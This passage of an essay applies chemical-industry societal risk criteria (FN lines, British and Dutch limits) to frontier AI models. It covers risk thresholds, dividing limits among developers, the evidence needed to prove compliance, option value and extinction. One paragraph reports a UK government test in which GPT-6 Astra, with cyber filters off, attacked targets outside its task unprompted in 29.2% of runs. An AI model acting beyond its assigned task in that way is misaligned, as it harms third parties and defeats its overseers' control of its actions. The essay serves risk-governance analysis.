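The formula contains N² because the standard deviation grows in proportion to N but only with the square root of p. With 1,000 sites, k = 3 and β = 0.03, it gives exactly the Dutch line, 10⁻³/N². This match depends on choosing that value of β, so the formula is better treated as an interpretation of the Dutch line than as a reason for it.

### Extending the British point to millions of deaths

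Neither criterion was meant for deaths in the millions, but as an exercise, a line through the British point (50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year) can be extended that far. At that point, C is 0.01 if α is 1 and 0.5 if α is 2. The middle column uses an α of 1.2, an exponent from the earlier comparison of Fleet A and Model B.

| | α = 1 | α = 1.2 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted frequency of 3 million deaths | 3 × 10⁻⁹ a year | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year |
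| Permitted frequency of 8 billion deaths | 10⁻¹² a year | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year | 8 × 10⁻²¹ a year |
| Fleet A exceeds the line by a factor of | 30,000 | 14,000 | 600 |
| Model B exceeds the line by a factor of | 30,000 | 270,000 | 1.8 billion |

Fleet A has about 300 accidents a year that each kill one person (N = 1), and the neutral line permits one such accident every hundred years. Model B's event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the neutral line permits it about once in 300 million years. Both exceed the line by the same factor, about 30,000, because they have the same expected deaths.

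A steeper line is stricter for Model B and more lenient for Fleet A. All three lines pass through the point for 50 deaths, so a steeper line is higher to the left of that point and lower to the right. If the lines met at N = 1 instead, Fleet A's factor would be the same for every slope. The ratio between the two factors doesn't depend on where the lines meet, and it matches the by-accident column in the earlier table of exponents.

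Whether either activity is allowed depends as much on the anchor as on the slope. A society that accepted Fleet A could set C at 300 instead of 0.01, and with α = 1, Model B would then just meet the limit too. So the factor of 30,000 reflects how strict a reference Canvey Island is for an activity as large as Fleet A, and doesn't show that Model B should have a stricter limit than Fleet A.

Both activities do better on individual risk. HSE sets the limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year and regards 1 in a million as very low. The inhabitants' risk of 1 in 200,000 lies between the two, in the region HSE calls tolerable. People accept a risk in this region for the benefits, provided the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

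The smallest limits in the table are of little practical use because nobody could show that a frontier model met them. A frequency of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year means once in about 18 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Even for chemical plants, according to Jonkman and colleagues, the calculated position of a risk contour can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the analyst's model and judgment, which is why the Dutch government prescribed a single model.

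### One site or a whole industry

Comparing Fleet A with the British line is partly unfair, because HSE wrote the criterion for a single site and Fleet A is a national industry. A country with 1,000 chemical sites that each just met the criterion could expect an accident with at least 50 deaths every five years. American road traffic, which killed more than 40,000 people in 2023, would exceed the neutral line by a factor in the millions.

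Applying the limit to a smaller unit, such as a vehicle or a user, can turn a fail into a pass without preventing any deaths. Each vehicle in Fleet A has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing a death each year, about 33 times below the neutral limit of 1 in 100. Every vehicle therefore passes, even though the fleet fails by a factor of 30,000. Similarly, if Model B had 100 million users who contributed equally to the chance of the event, each user's share would be 10⁻¹² a year, well under the limit for 3 million deaths.

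Pipelines have no natural unit either. At a meeting described by UKOPA (2007), HSE accepted one kilometre of pipeline as equivalent to a medium-sized site, because the perimeter of such a site is about that long. An existing industry code applied its own line to each mile (1.6 kilometres). The same line is stricter when applied to a longer stretch, because all the accidents along that stretch count towards it.

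Jongejan gives an example in which applying a risk limit to each kilometre leads to a worse result. On one 25-kilometre road, every kilometre just meets the Dutch limit for transporting dangerous goods. On another, a single kilometre exceeds the limit fivefold and the other 24 have very low risk. A regulator who checks each kilometre separately would approve the first road and reject the second, although the second has less total risk.

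The Dutch committee's rule suits Fleet A and Model B better because it covers a whole country. It limits expected deaths plus three standard deviations, a total of about 350 for Fleet A if crashes are independent and about 90,000 for Model B. Both fail even if β is 1, which gives a limit of 100, but Model B's total is about 260 times Fleet A's. If the correlation between any two vehicles is 0.001, Fleet A's total rises to about 1,950. The rule therefore penalises shared software faults, which an FN line doesn't capture if the faulty vehicles crash one at a time and each crash counts as a separate accident.

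Societies also live with risks far above these lines. In 2010, Jonkman and colleagues made preliminary estimates of the flood risk in Dutch areas surrounded by dikes or high ground. For the eight areas with the highest societal risk, a line with α = 2 would have needed a C of between 27 and 150 to permit the risk, compared with 0.001 for a factory. A region is much larger than a factory, and moving or protecting hundreds of thousands of people is expensive.

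Jongejan thinks limits should differ between activities if their costs of reducing risk differ, because a societal criterion exists to balance the harm from large accidents against the cost of preventing them. He argues that those who press for uniform criteria confuse efficiency with fairness. If he is right, a society can consistently set different limits for vehicles and frontier models even if it has no aversion to catastrophe.

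### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander make the most serious criticism of FN lines in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). They argue that the lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

Applying the neutral British line, 10⁻²/N, to two imaginary sites shows how a line can give an unreasonable result. Site P could have accidents of every size from 1 to 1,000 deaths, and its curve runs just under the line over that whole range. Site Q can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

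| | Site P | Site Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | about 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Highest ratio of the curve to the line | just under 1 | 2 |
| Verdict | passes | fails |

The figure for Site P is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000). *F-N Criterion lines*, by the engineer Niels Peter Høj, uses this sum to make the same criticism. Site P kills nearly four times as many people on average as Site Q, but Site Q fails because the line permits 100 deaths only once in 10,000 years. Catastrophe aversion can't justify this result. With γ = 2, Site P's expected harm is about ten times Site Q's, because Site P could have accidents with many more than 100 deaths.

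The test's weakness is that the result depends on only one point on each curve. A regulator divides the curve by the line at every N and keeps the highest ratio. If that ratio is above 1, the site fails. Evans and Verlander identify this as a minimax rule, which tries to make the worst feature of an option as small as possible. Unlike the maximin rule, it takes probabilities into account, but it still ignores most of the information about a site's accidents.

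This would matter for a model that caused both Fleet A's everyday deaths and Model B's catastrophe. Its expected deaths would be 600 a year, twice as many as either alone. But its curve would still exceed the neutral line by a factor of 30,000, because the everyday deaths determine the ratio at N = 1 and the catastrophe determines it at 3 million. A regulator who relied on that ratio would see no difference between this model and Model B.

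The charge of inconsistency concerns combined activities. If two systems are each just tolerable, both together should be just tolerable under the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample with the line 1/N. One system has a 10-death accident every ten years and the other a 100-death accident every hundred years, so each exactly meets the line. The combined limit is 2/N. Accidents with at least 10 deaths happen 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, and those with at least 100 deaths happen 0.01 times a year against a limit of 0.02. The combined frequency is therefore at most 0.55 of the limit, and a company that owned both systems would seem to have room for more risk, although neither has become safer.

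Jongejan notes that moving flights between two airlines could change whether a regulator considers them tolerable, and that splitting a large plant into several legal entities could have a similar effect. Dutch rules at first discouraged such splits because each new entity counted as a neighbour exposed to the others' individual risk, but a 2004 decree dropped that provision.

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility, meaning average harm, calculated as in the earlier comparison of Fleet A and Model B. If harm is the number of deaths, Site Q is better than Site P, and in the counterexample each system has one expected death a year and the pair has two. A catastrophe-averse regulator can measure harm as d^γ instead, with γ above 1, and still add the totals for separate accidents. HSE's move towards expected deaths is a neutral version of this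 rule. Its guidance put the upper boundary at 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year, the same as Site P. Site Q is well below that boundary.

A regulator who used d^γ would also have to look at what her aversion implies. Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs per death and shows that, with α = 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs. With α = 3 the figure is 7,000 trillion, more than 70 times annual world output. For Model B's event, α = 2 would imply a loss worth more than 600,000 years of world output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents, as a neutral planner would, instead of representing them with a steep line.

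Defenders of FN lines mostly concede the theoretical objection. Jongejan shows that a fixed line can't represent a regulator's expected disutility. Suppose a regulator measures an accident's harm by the square of the number of deaths, and considers a plant just acceptable if it has a 10-death accident once in 100 years and a 100-death accident once in 10,000 years. The two accidents contribute equally to the expected harm, so if the larger one became impossible, she should permit the smaller one twice as often. A line drawn along the plant's original curve would permit it only 1% more often. Jongejan still considers such lines practical tools for roughly balancing risk against other interests, since a full cost-benefit analysis can be slow and expensive and the effects of a large accident on society are hard to value. Jonkman and colleagues add that the lines have proved useful in Dutch policy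 on major hazards. HSE also called FN curves "a helpful tool if used sensibly", in the absence of much else.

This defence is reasonable for a guide value that officials can exceed if they explain why, because they can look at the whole curve and see that Site Q is safer than Site P. The defence is much weaker for a fixed limit on Model B. Experience with chemical plants can't show whether a line is reasonable at 3 million deaths, and a small change in the line's slope changes the frequency permitted at that point by orders of magnitude.

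## Applying scale-dependent limits to frontier models

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the risk from frontier models. Most of these proposals explain how to choose a limit, or how to sort models into risk categories, but don't set a numerical limit like the British or Dutch one. A reader has to work out from the method whether such a proposal is catastrophe averse.

### What researchers have proposed

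Koessler and colleagues, who recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, describe how one leads to the other. A company first decides what probability of a given harm it will accept. It then builds risk models, which trace the routes from a model's abilities to that harm, and uses them to find the ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. Suppose the limit for an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 a year. If analysts put the chance at 1 in 50,000 for a model that can explain textbook biology, and at 1 in 2,000 for one that can guide a beginner through laboratory work, the capability threshold belongs somewhere between those two abilities. (These numbers are invented.)

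They propose no figure for AI and no rule for how the probability should fall as the harm grows. Copying another industry's limit wouldn't settle the matter either, because a regulator could find precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 10⁻¹¹, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

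*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held to plan a common standard. It proposes sorting models into tiers by expected harm, stated where possible as an "X% chance of Y harm", and requiring particular safeguards in each tier. If expected harm determines the tier, the permitted probability halves when the harm doubles, so the limit is neutral.

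Their numerical illustration may not be catastrophe averse. They write that an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. The highest acceptable probability is then between 17 and 95 times as high for the minor harm as for the serious one. If the serious harm were a thousand times worse, these limits would allow at least ten times as much expected harm from it as from the minor one, which is catastrophe acceptance. The percentages are only examples, but a table of risk categories can easily imply an attitude to catastrophe that nobody intended.

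Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, which would be larger in the higher tiers and where measurement is poor. This would probably make the limit on Model B stricter, because its risk is hard to measure. But the tiers depend on expected harm, not on how many people die at once. If the estimates for Fleet A and Model B were equally reliable, both would get the same buffer.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, would combine severity with likelihood to decide which risks are intolerable. They give graded bands of deaths as an example of a severity scale (0–10, 11–100 and so on), but decline to recommend a standard scale or definitive probabilities. A neutral regulator could lower the permitted probability tenfold from each band to the next, and a catastrophe-averse one could lower it a hundredfold.

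Raman and colleagues recommend capability thresholds for weapons and hacking. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning and carrying out an attack. They admit that a novice's access to such knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Without a reliable estimate of that chance, they prefer to err on the side of safety.

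Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come closest to a numerical limit. For cyberattacks they calculate

expected yearly harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success,

subtract the harm that would happen without AI, and compare the result with $1 billion a year. They take that figure from California and New York laws on catastrophic risk, which refer to death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. California's figure applies to a single incident, but they use it as a rough reference for a yearly average. On this measure an attack that costs $1 billion could happen once a year, and one that costs $1 trillion once in a thousand years. The permitted frequency falls exactly in proportion to the harm. Fleet A and Model B each cause $2.4 billion of expected harm a year at $8 million per death, so if the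 same reference applied to deaths, both would exceed it by the same factor.

| Proposal | Severity scale | Numerical limit | How the permitted probability falls as harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Deaths, injuries, economic damage or harmful events | None | Left open |
| Caputo and colleagues | Lives, economic damage or other measures | Illustrations only | In proportion, before safety buffers |
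| Raman and colleagues | Bands of deaths, as an example | None | Left open |
| Anterola and colleagues | Dollars for cyberattacks, casualties for biology | $1 billion of expected harm a year, for cyberattacks | In proportion |

Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of additional harm a year if the public could use it over the internet. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The measure therefore mostly reflects harm like Fleet A's, and a model could fail the test without making any catastrophe more likely. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, and they assume that AI gives defenders no help. If AI-assisted defense offset three-quarters of the harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

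### What companies have to state

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires measurable thresholds for systemic risk. These thresholds are tiers based on what a model can do, and companies can add estimates of risk. A tier is measurable if someone can check whether a model has reached it, so a company can meet the requirement with a test score, without stating what probability of disaster it accepts.

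*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%.

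None of the twelve policies combined a severity threshold with a probability threshold. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. But neither policy gave an acceptable probability for such a harm, so neither can be used to distinguish Model B from a model with a 1 in 10 chance of the same event.

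The scores measure companies' written policies, not their behavior, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involved judgment. They also chose a demanding standard, since the aviation and nuclear power industries had decades to develop theirs. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment period.

Later reviews describe similar gaps. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), company thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons, which identify the right worry but aren't precise enough to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria for accepting risk among the unresolved problems, and notes that most AI-specific standards were written for narrow systems, before frontier models existed. The vehicle rules contain only one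 number, in an optional footnote, but they are still more explicit about acceptable risk than these company policies.

### What the threshold did for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's policy has two capability thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. As Anterola and colleagues quote it, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

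On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in this category, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The threshold did affect how OpenAI developed and released the model. Reuters had reported in August that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

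The threshold limited who could use a dangerous ability, and under what controls. It didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing the model, and it set no maximum for the chance that somebody would bypass the restrictions and cause a disaster. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the test removed one of the model's main protections, the risk to the public also depends on how often the protections fail and what an attack would damage.

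A risk threshold would give auditors something to test, which the label "Critical" doesn't. For example, Anterola and colleagues estimate that to reduce expected harm from a model like Mythos Preview to $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under unrestricted public access. That percentage depends on their assumptions.

A company's threshold also has no effect on its competitors. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. The model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but the company's policy had no cyber threshold.

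### Dividing a limit among developers and releases

Model B's figure is for one model, but the public faces the combined risk from all models. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together. If governments set one limit for the world, someone has to divide it among the companies.

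Suppose they set the limit for an event like Model B's at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year from all frontier models combined. If ten developers each have five releases in use, that limit covers fifty releases.

| Share of the limit | Permitted chance a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| The world | 1 in 10,000 | 300 |
| Each developer | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| Each release | 1 in 500,000 | 6 |

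If each developer instead applied the 1 in 10,000 limit to every release separately, all fifty releases could pass with a combined chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 200 a year. Expected deaths would then be about 15,000 a year, fifty times what the governments intended.

Equal shares are simple but wasteful, because most releases may be far from dangerous. Suppose 45 of the fifty are weak models that can easily stay below 1 in 10 million each. Together they use less than 5% of the world's allowance, which leaves the five strongest models about 1 in 52,000 each, nearly ten times an equal share. Somebody would have to decide which models count as weak, and developers would have a stake in that decision.

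The limit may also need to be divided among kinds of harm. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but an operator with little toxic risk could now use more of the allowance for debris. A single limit for frontier models would give developers the same flexibility, but they would have to add up estimates of very different quality for biology, hacking and loss of control.

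Each model's share shrinks as more models are released. If every developer adds five releases a year and withdraws none, 150 models will be in use after two years, and an equal share will be 1 in 1.5 million. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but Raman and colleagues note that it can't effectively withdraw one whose weights it has published. An open release would therefore use up part of every later year's allowance.

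Adding up the shares also assumes that each release brings a separate risk. Suppose a single group will attempt an attack this year, and any of the ten developers' models could give it the help it needs. Its chance of success is 1 in 10,000 with that help and zero without it. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, because the group would use another. All ten models would therefore pass a test of marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what already exists, even though together they create a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack.

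This problem arises in practice. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Raman and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with those already available is a slippery slope. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline would attribute the whole 1 in 10,000 risk to each of the ten developers, and these risks would add up to ten times the true total. A regulator could divide the risk equally among the developers, but would need to know that the models were substitutes.

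### Proving that a model meets its limit

If deaths happen at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without a death, a regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. This is why Fleet A would need 30 million death-free hours to show that it meets the EU figure. If one death occurs, it would need about 47 million hours instead.

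| Limit | Event-free record needed |
|---|---|
| EU vehicle figure, 10⁻⁷ an hour | 30 million vehicle-hours |
| World limit in the example, 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 years |
| One release's equal share, 1 in 500,000 a year | 1.5 million years |
| Neutral British line at 3 million deaths, about 3 × 10⁻⁹ a year | 900 million years |

Pooling evidence from the fifty releases would still mean waiting 30,000 years, because they provide fifty release-years of evidence every year but each has a limit fifty times lower than the world's. Developers would replace the models long before then. Four years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual chance of catastrophe above about 53%.

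Small samples are a problem even in tests of ability, where a trial takes hours instead of a year. Anterola and colleagues list several models that failed the simulated network attack in all ten attempts, and put their success rates below 5%. Ten failures are too few to establish that, because by the same reasoning the true rate could be as high as 26%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

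Their proposed threshold has a related flaw. It would trigger extra safeguards when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, which is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky attempt. But with the interval they specify, any success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky attempt would be enough to trigger the safeguards.

### Scenario models and expert judgment

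Analysts can break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, since evidence about the steps is easier to get than evidence about the whole. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage, given that the attacker has reached it. An attacker with alternative routes has a higher chance of success than with any one of them alone. For example, two independent ways of obtaining a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of working, give a 19% chance that at least one works.

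Multiplying the chances of success at each stage also magnifies any errors in them. If one group makes an attempt each year and has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of six stages, its annual chance of success is 1 in a million, which is within the release's share of 1 in 500,000. If the true chance at every stage is 2 in 10, the result is 64 times higher, about 1 in 16,000, which is 32 times the release's share. No laboratory study is likely to distinguish a 1 in 10 chance from a 2 in 10 chance at every stage.

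Scenario models are still useful for identifying which step matters. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model that helps only with information may not raise the overall chance of catastrophe much as long as the physical stages remain difficult. In the example, perfect help with planning would raise the chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. That increase is small in absolute terms, but if the catastrophe would kill 3 million people, it adds 27 expected deaths a year, several times the release's share of six. Controls on materials might reduce the danger as effectively as restrictions on the model.

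*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. Analysts can update the whole network when they learn something about one event. This method suits hacking, where small attacks happen constantly and leave records, better than it suits biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a numerical limit. Yet a pathogen is one of the more plausible ways a model could cause an event like Model B's.

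The scenario model itself may also be wrong. Suppose it gives a yearly probability of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its builders missed an important route to catastrophe, in which case the true probability is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about one in a million, 300 times the neutral British limit. Below a certain level, a lower estimate provides little information unless people are also extremely confident in the method that produced it.

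Expert judgment can fill gaps in a scenario model, but the estimates described earlier, from 0.01% to more than 20% over five years for differently defined catastrophes, vary far too widely to test a limit of this kind. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, which makes it harder for a company to get the total it wants. This protects well against bias, but it doesn't help if all the assessors lack the same information, and nobody can check their accuracy on events that have never happened.

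### Placing the burden of proof on the developer

Since the evidence will often be inconclusive, the rule for inconclusive evidence may matter more than the limit. Raman and colleagues would make developers demonstrate safety before release, and one test they suggest is whether the upper end of a confidence interval is below the threshold. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the evidence supports anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. That evidence can't show whether the model meets the limit, so the model will be kept off the market if the developer has the burden of proof and sold if the regulator has it.

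There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer, who knows the model best, profits from its release and can pay for better tests. Vehicle manufacturers already carry a similar burden when they must produce a safety case, so regulators can ask the same of AI companies without appealing to catastrophe aversion. The rule would still be harder on Model B than on Fleet A, because Fleet A can produce the evidence within days.

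The drawback is that society may lose the benefits of models that were in fact safe enough, and this loss grows as the limit falls. At about 3 × 10⁻⁹ a year, no available evidence could satisfy a sceptical regulator, and the burden of proof would amount to a ban on any model for which the event was a serious possibility. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes an extreme case in which even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity in a standard risk assessment appear infinite, so no probability above zero would be low enough.

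A government might want such a ban, but it should defend the ban openly instead of presenting it as a numerical limit that developers could meet with more effort. If it wants some frontier models to be released, it needs requirements that can be tested, such as a maximum rate at which testers get past the safeguards, with enough trials to measure that rate. The world limit can guide how strict those requirements are, even though nobody can observe whether it is being met.

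## Irreversible harm and human extinction

The argument's second premise covers irreversible harm as well as bunched harm. Bunching is a weak reason for a stricter limit once a planner has counted indirect losses, but irreversibility may be a better one.

### What counts as irreversible

Taken literally, "irreversible" doesn't distinguish Fleet A from Model B, because every death is irreversible, including each of Fleet A's 300 a year. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs in one direction, so even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working can't be undone. Permanence alone is also a poor reason for precaution, since even losing a wisdom tooth is permanent. Many losses fall between fully reversible and irreversible, such as a felled forest, which can grow back, but only slowly and expensively.

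Sunstein finds two more useful meanings of irreversibility. In economics, a decision is irreversible if it prevents people from choosing differently when they know more. In environmental ethics, a loss is irreversible if what was lost was unique, like a species, and no amount of anything else can replace it. The first meaning supports paying extra to keep a choice open. The second is a reason to consider the loss in its own terms, but it doesn't establish how much to pay to prevent it.

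For vehicles and frontier models, the losses that matter are those a society can't recover from or can't learn from. After a driverless car kills somebody, investigators can find the fault and the operator can correct it in every other car with a software update. A developer can similarly correct or switch off a model on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published, because anybody may have kept a copy.

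Recalling a product does not necessarily undo its harm, however. If somebody has already used a model to make a pathogen, switching the model off will not stop the outbreak. Publishing the weights of a harmless model cannot be reversed, but it harms nobody. A regulator therefore has to ask both whether she could withdraw the model and whether doing so would still help.

### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 why a decision that can't be undone deserves extra caution. Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, but they can't reverse the logging. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

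Suppose a developer can release a model in either of two periods. Release yields benefits of 10 in each period. There is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it at any time causes an irreversible loss of 1,500. If the developer waits one period, it learns for certain whether the model is safe.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − 1% × 1,500 | 5 |
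| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0 + 99% × 10 | 9.9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 0 + 10 − 1% × 1,500 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If the developer learns the truth by waiting, waiting is worth 4.9 more than releasing the model at once. If it learns nothing, its best remaining option is to withhold the model permanently, which is worth 0, so releasing at once would have been better.

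The result also depends on irreversibility. Suppose the probability of danger is the same, but the developer could discover the danger after one period of use and stop it at a loss of 100. Releasing now would then be worth 10 + 99% × 10 − 1% × 100 = 18.9, nearly twice as much as waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. For the second period,

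option value = E[max(release, withhold)] − max(E[release], E[withhold]).

The first term is the expected value of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the value of choosing based only on the average. In the example, they are 9.9 and 0. Their difference, the option value, is never negative, because a developer who learns something can always ignore it. But a positive option value doesn't prove that waiting is right. Without learning, waiting is worth 5 less than releasing now, so adding the option value of 9.9 gives waiting an advantage of 4.9.

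Fisher stresses that this kind of option value doesn't depend on risk aversion. It doesn't depend on catastrophe aversion either, since the table would be the same if the 1,500 deaths occurred separately over a century. A catastrophe-neutral regulator therefore has a reason to be more careful with Model B than with Fleet A, provided that Model B's harm is harder to stop and she would learn something by waiting. This reason affects when a developer may release a model, but it doesn't settle how much risk the regulator should finally accept.

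The case for waiting weakens quickly when the numbers change. If the chance of danger is 0.5%, releasing now is worth 12.5 and waiting only 9.95. Waiting also rarely reveals for certain whether a model is dangerous. Suppose the developer spends the first period on a test that never flags a safe model but misses some dangerous ones. The test has to catch about two-thirds of dangerous models before waiting beats immediate release. If it catches only half, waiting is worth 2.45.

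A developer can also choose a partial release. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when the choice isn't all or nothing. Suppose the developer first gives a few trusted users access to the model on its own servers, and this trial yields benefits of 2, reveals any danger and can't cause the large loss. That plan is worth 2 + 9.9 = 11.9, more than either waiting or releasing to everyone. OpenAI similarly gave Astra to selected organisations first. However, a small trial may not reveal the danger, because trusted users are unlikely to try to make a weapon.

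Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, based his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this reasoning. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He distinguished this from a second principle, which calls for special precautions against worst cases.

In a later paper, Sunstein points out that any choice may cause irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long that the judge Richard Posner described cutting emissions early as buying an option. But money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a country that burns less coal may build nuclear plants, which carry lasting dangers. Sunstein still thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify investing more in cutting emissions.

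If an AI model would have helped to cure a disease, the deaths of patients while the developer waits are as irreversible as any deaths the model might cause. The two-period example already counts these patients in the benefits of 10 that the developer gives up by waiting. Waiting still has option value, because a regulator who waits this year can approve the model next year. But each death weakens the case for waiting, and if enough patients die, the loss outweighs the option value.

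### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A regulator may wait and still learn very little about the most extreme outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that this lack of knowledge can make cost-benefit analysis unworkable for "fat-tailed" risks, where the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. He called this result the dismal theorem.

An example shows the mechanism. Suppose the harm of being poor is measured as 1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's level. Living on half of today's consumption then counts as a harm of 2, living on a quarter as 4, and so on without limit. Now suppose the chance of falling to a half is 1 in 2,000, to a quarter 1 in 4,000, to an eighth 1 in 8,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 0.001 to the expected harm. The list never ends, so the total is infinite, although the chance that anything at all goes wrong is only 1 in 1,000.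 (Weitzman's theorem concerns how much a society should give up now to secure a little more consumption later, but the amount becomes infinite for the same kind of reason.)

According to Rheinberger and Treich, the debate about the theorem has centred on the limitations of Weitzman's proposed utility function. In the example, the total is infinite only because harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If harm is capped, the total is finite. It is 0.011 with a maximum harm of 1,024 and 0.021 with a maximum of about a million. One critic, Millner, proposed a framework in which catastrophes contribute less to the total loss.

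The theorem is a weak objection to Model B if a regulator counts only deaths among people now alive, because at most about 8 billion people can die. It could be a stronger objection if she also counts future people, whose number has no obvious maximum.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everybody. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. The surveys described earlier, which used 80% instead of 99%, suggest that he was right about most people. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

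In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills everyone, which is only 80 million more deaths. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Parfit observed that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction might prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

Suppose, conservatively, that without a catastrophe 100 million people would be born each year for the next 10,000 years, a trillion in all. Extinction would then mean the loss of just over a trillion lives, counting both deaths and prevented births. Even if the war that kills 99% of people also prevented every birth for 500 years before humanity recovered, about 58 billion lives would be lost, roughly a seventeenth as many.

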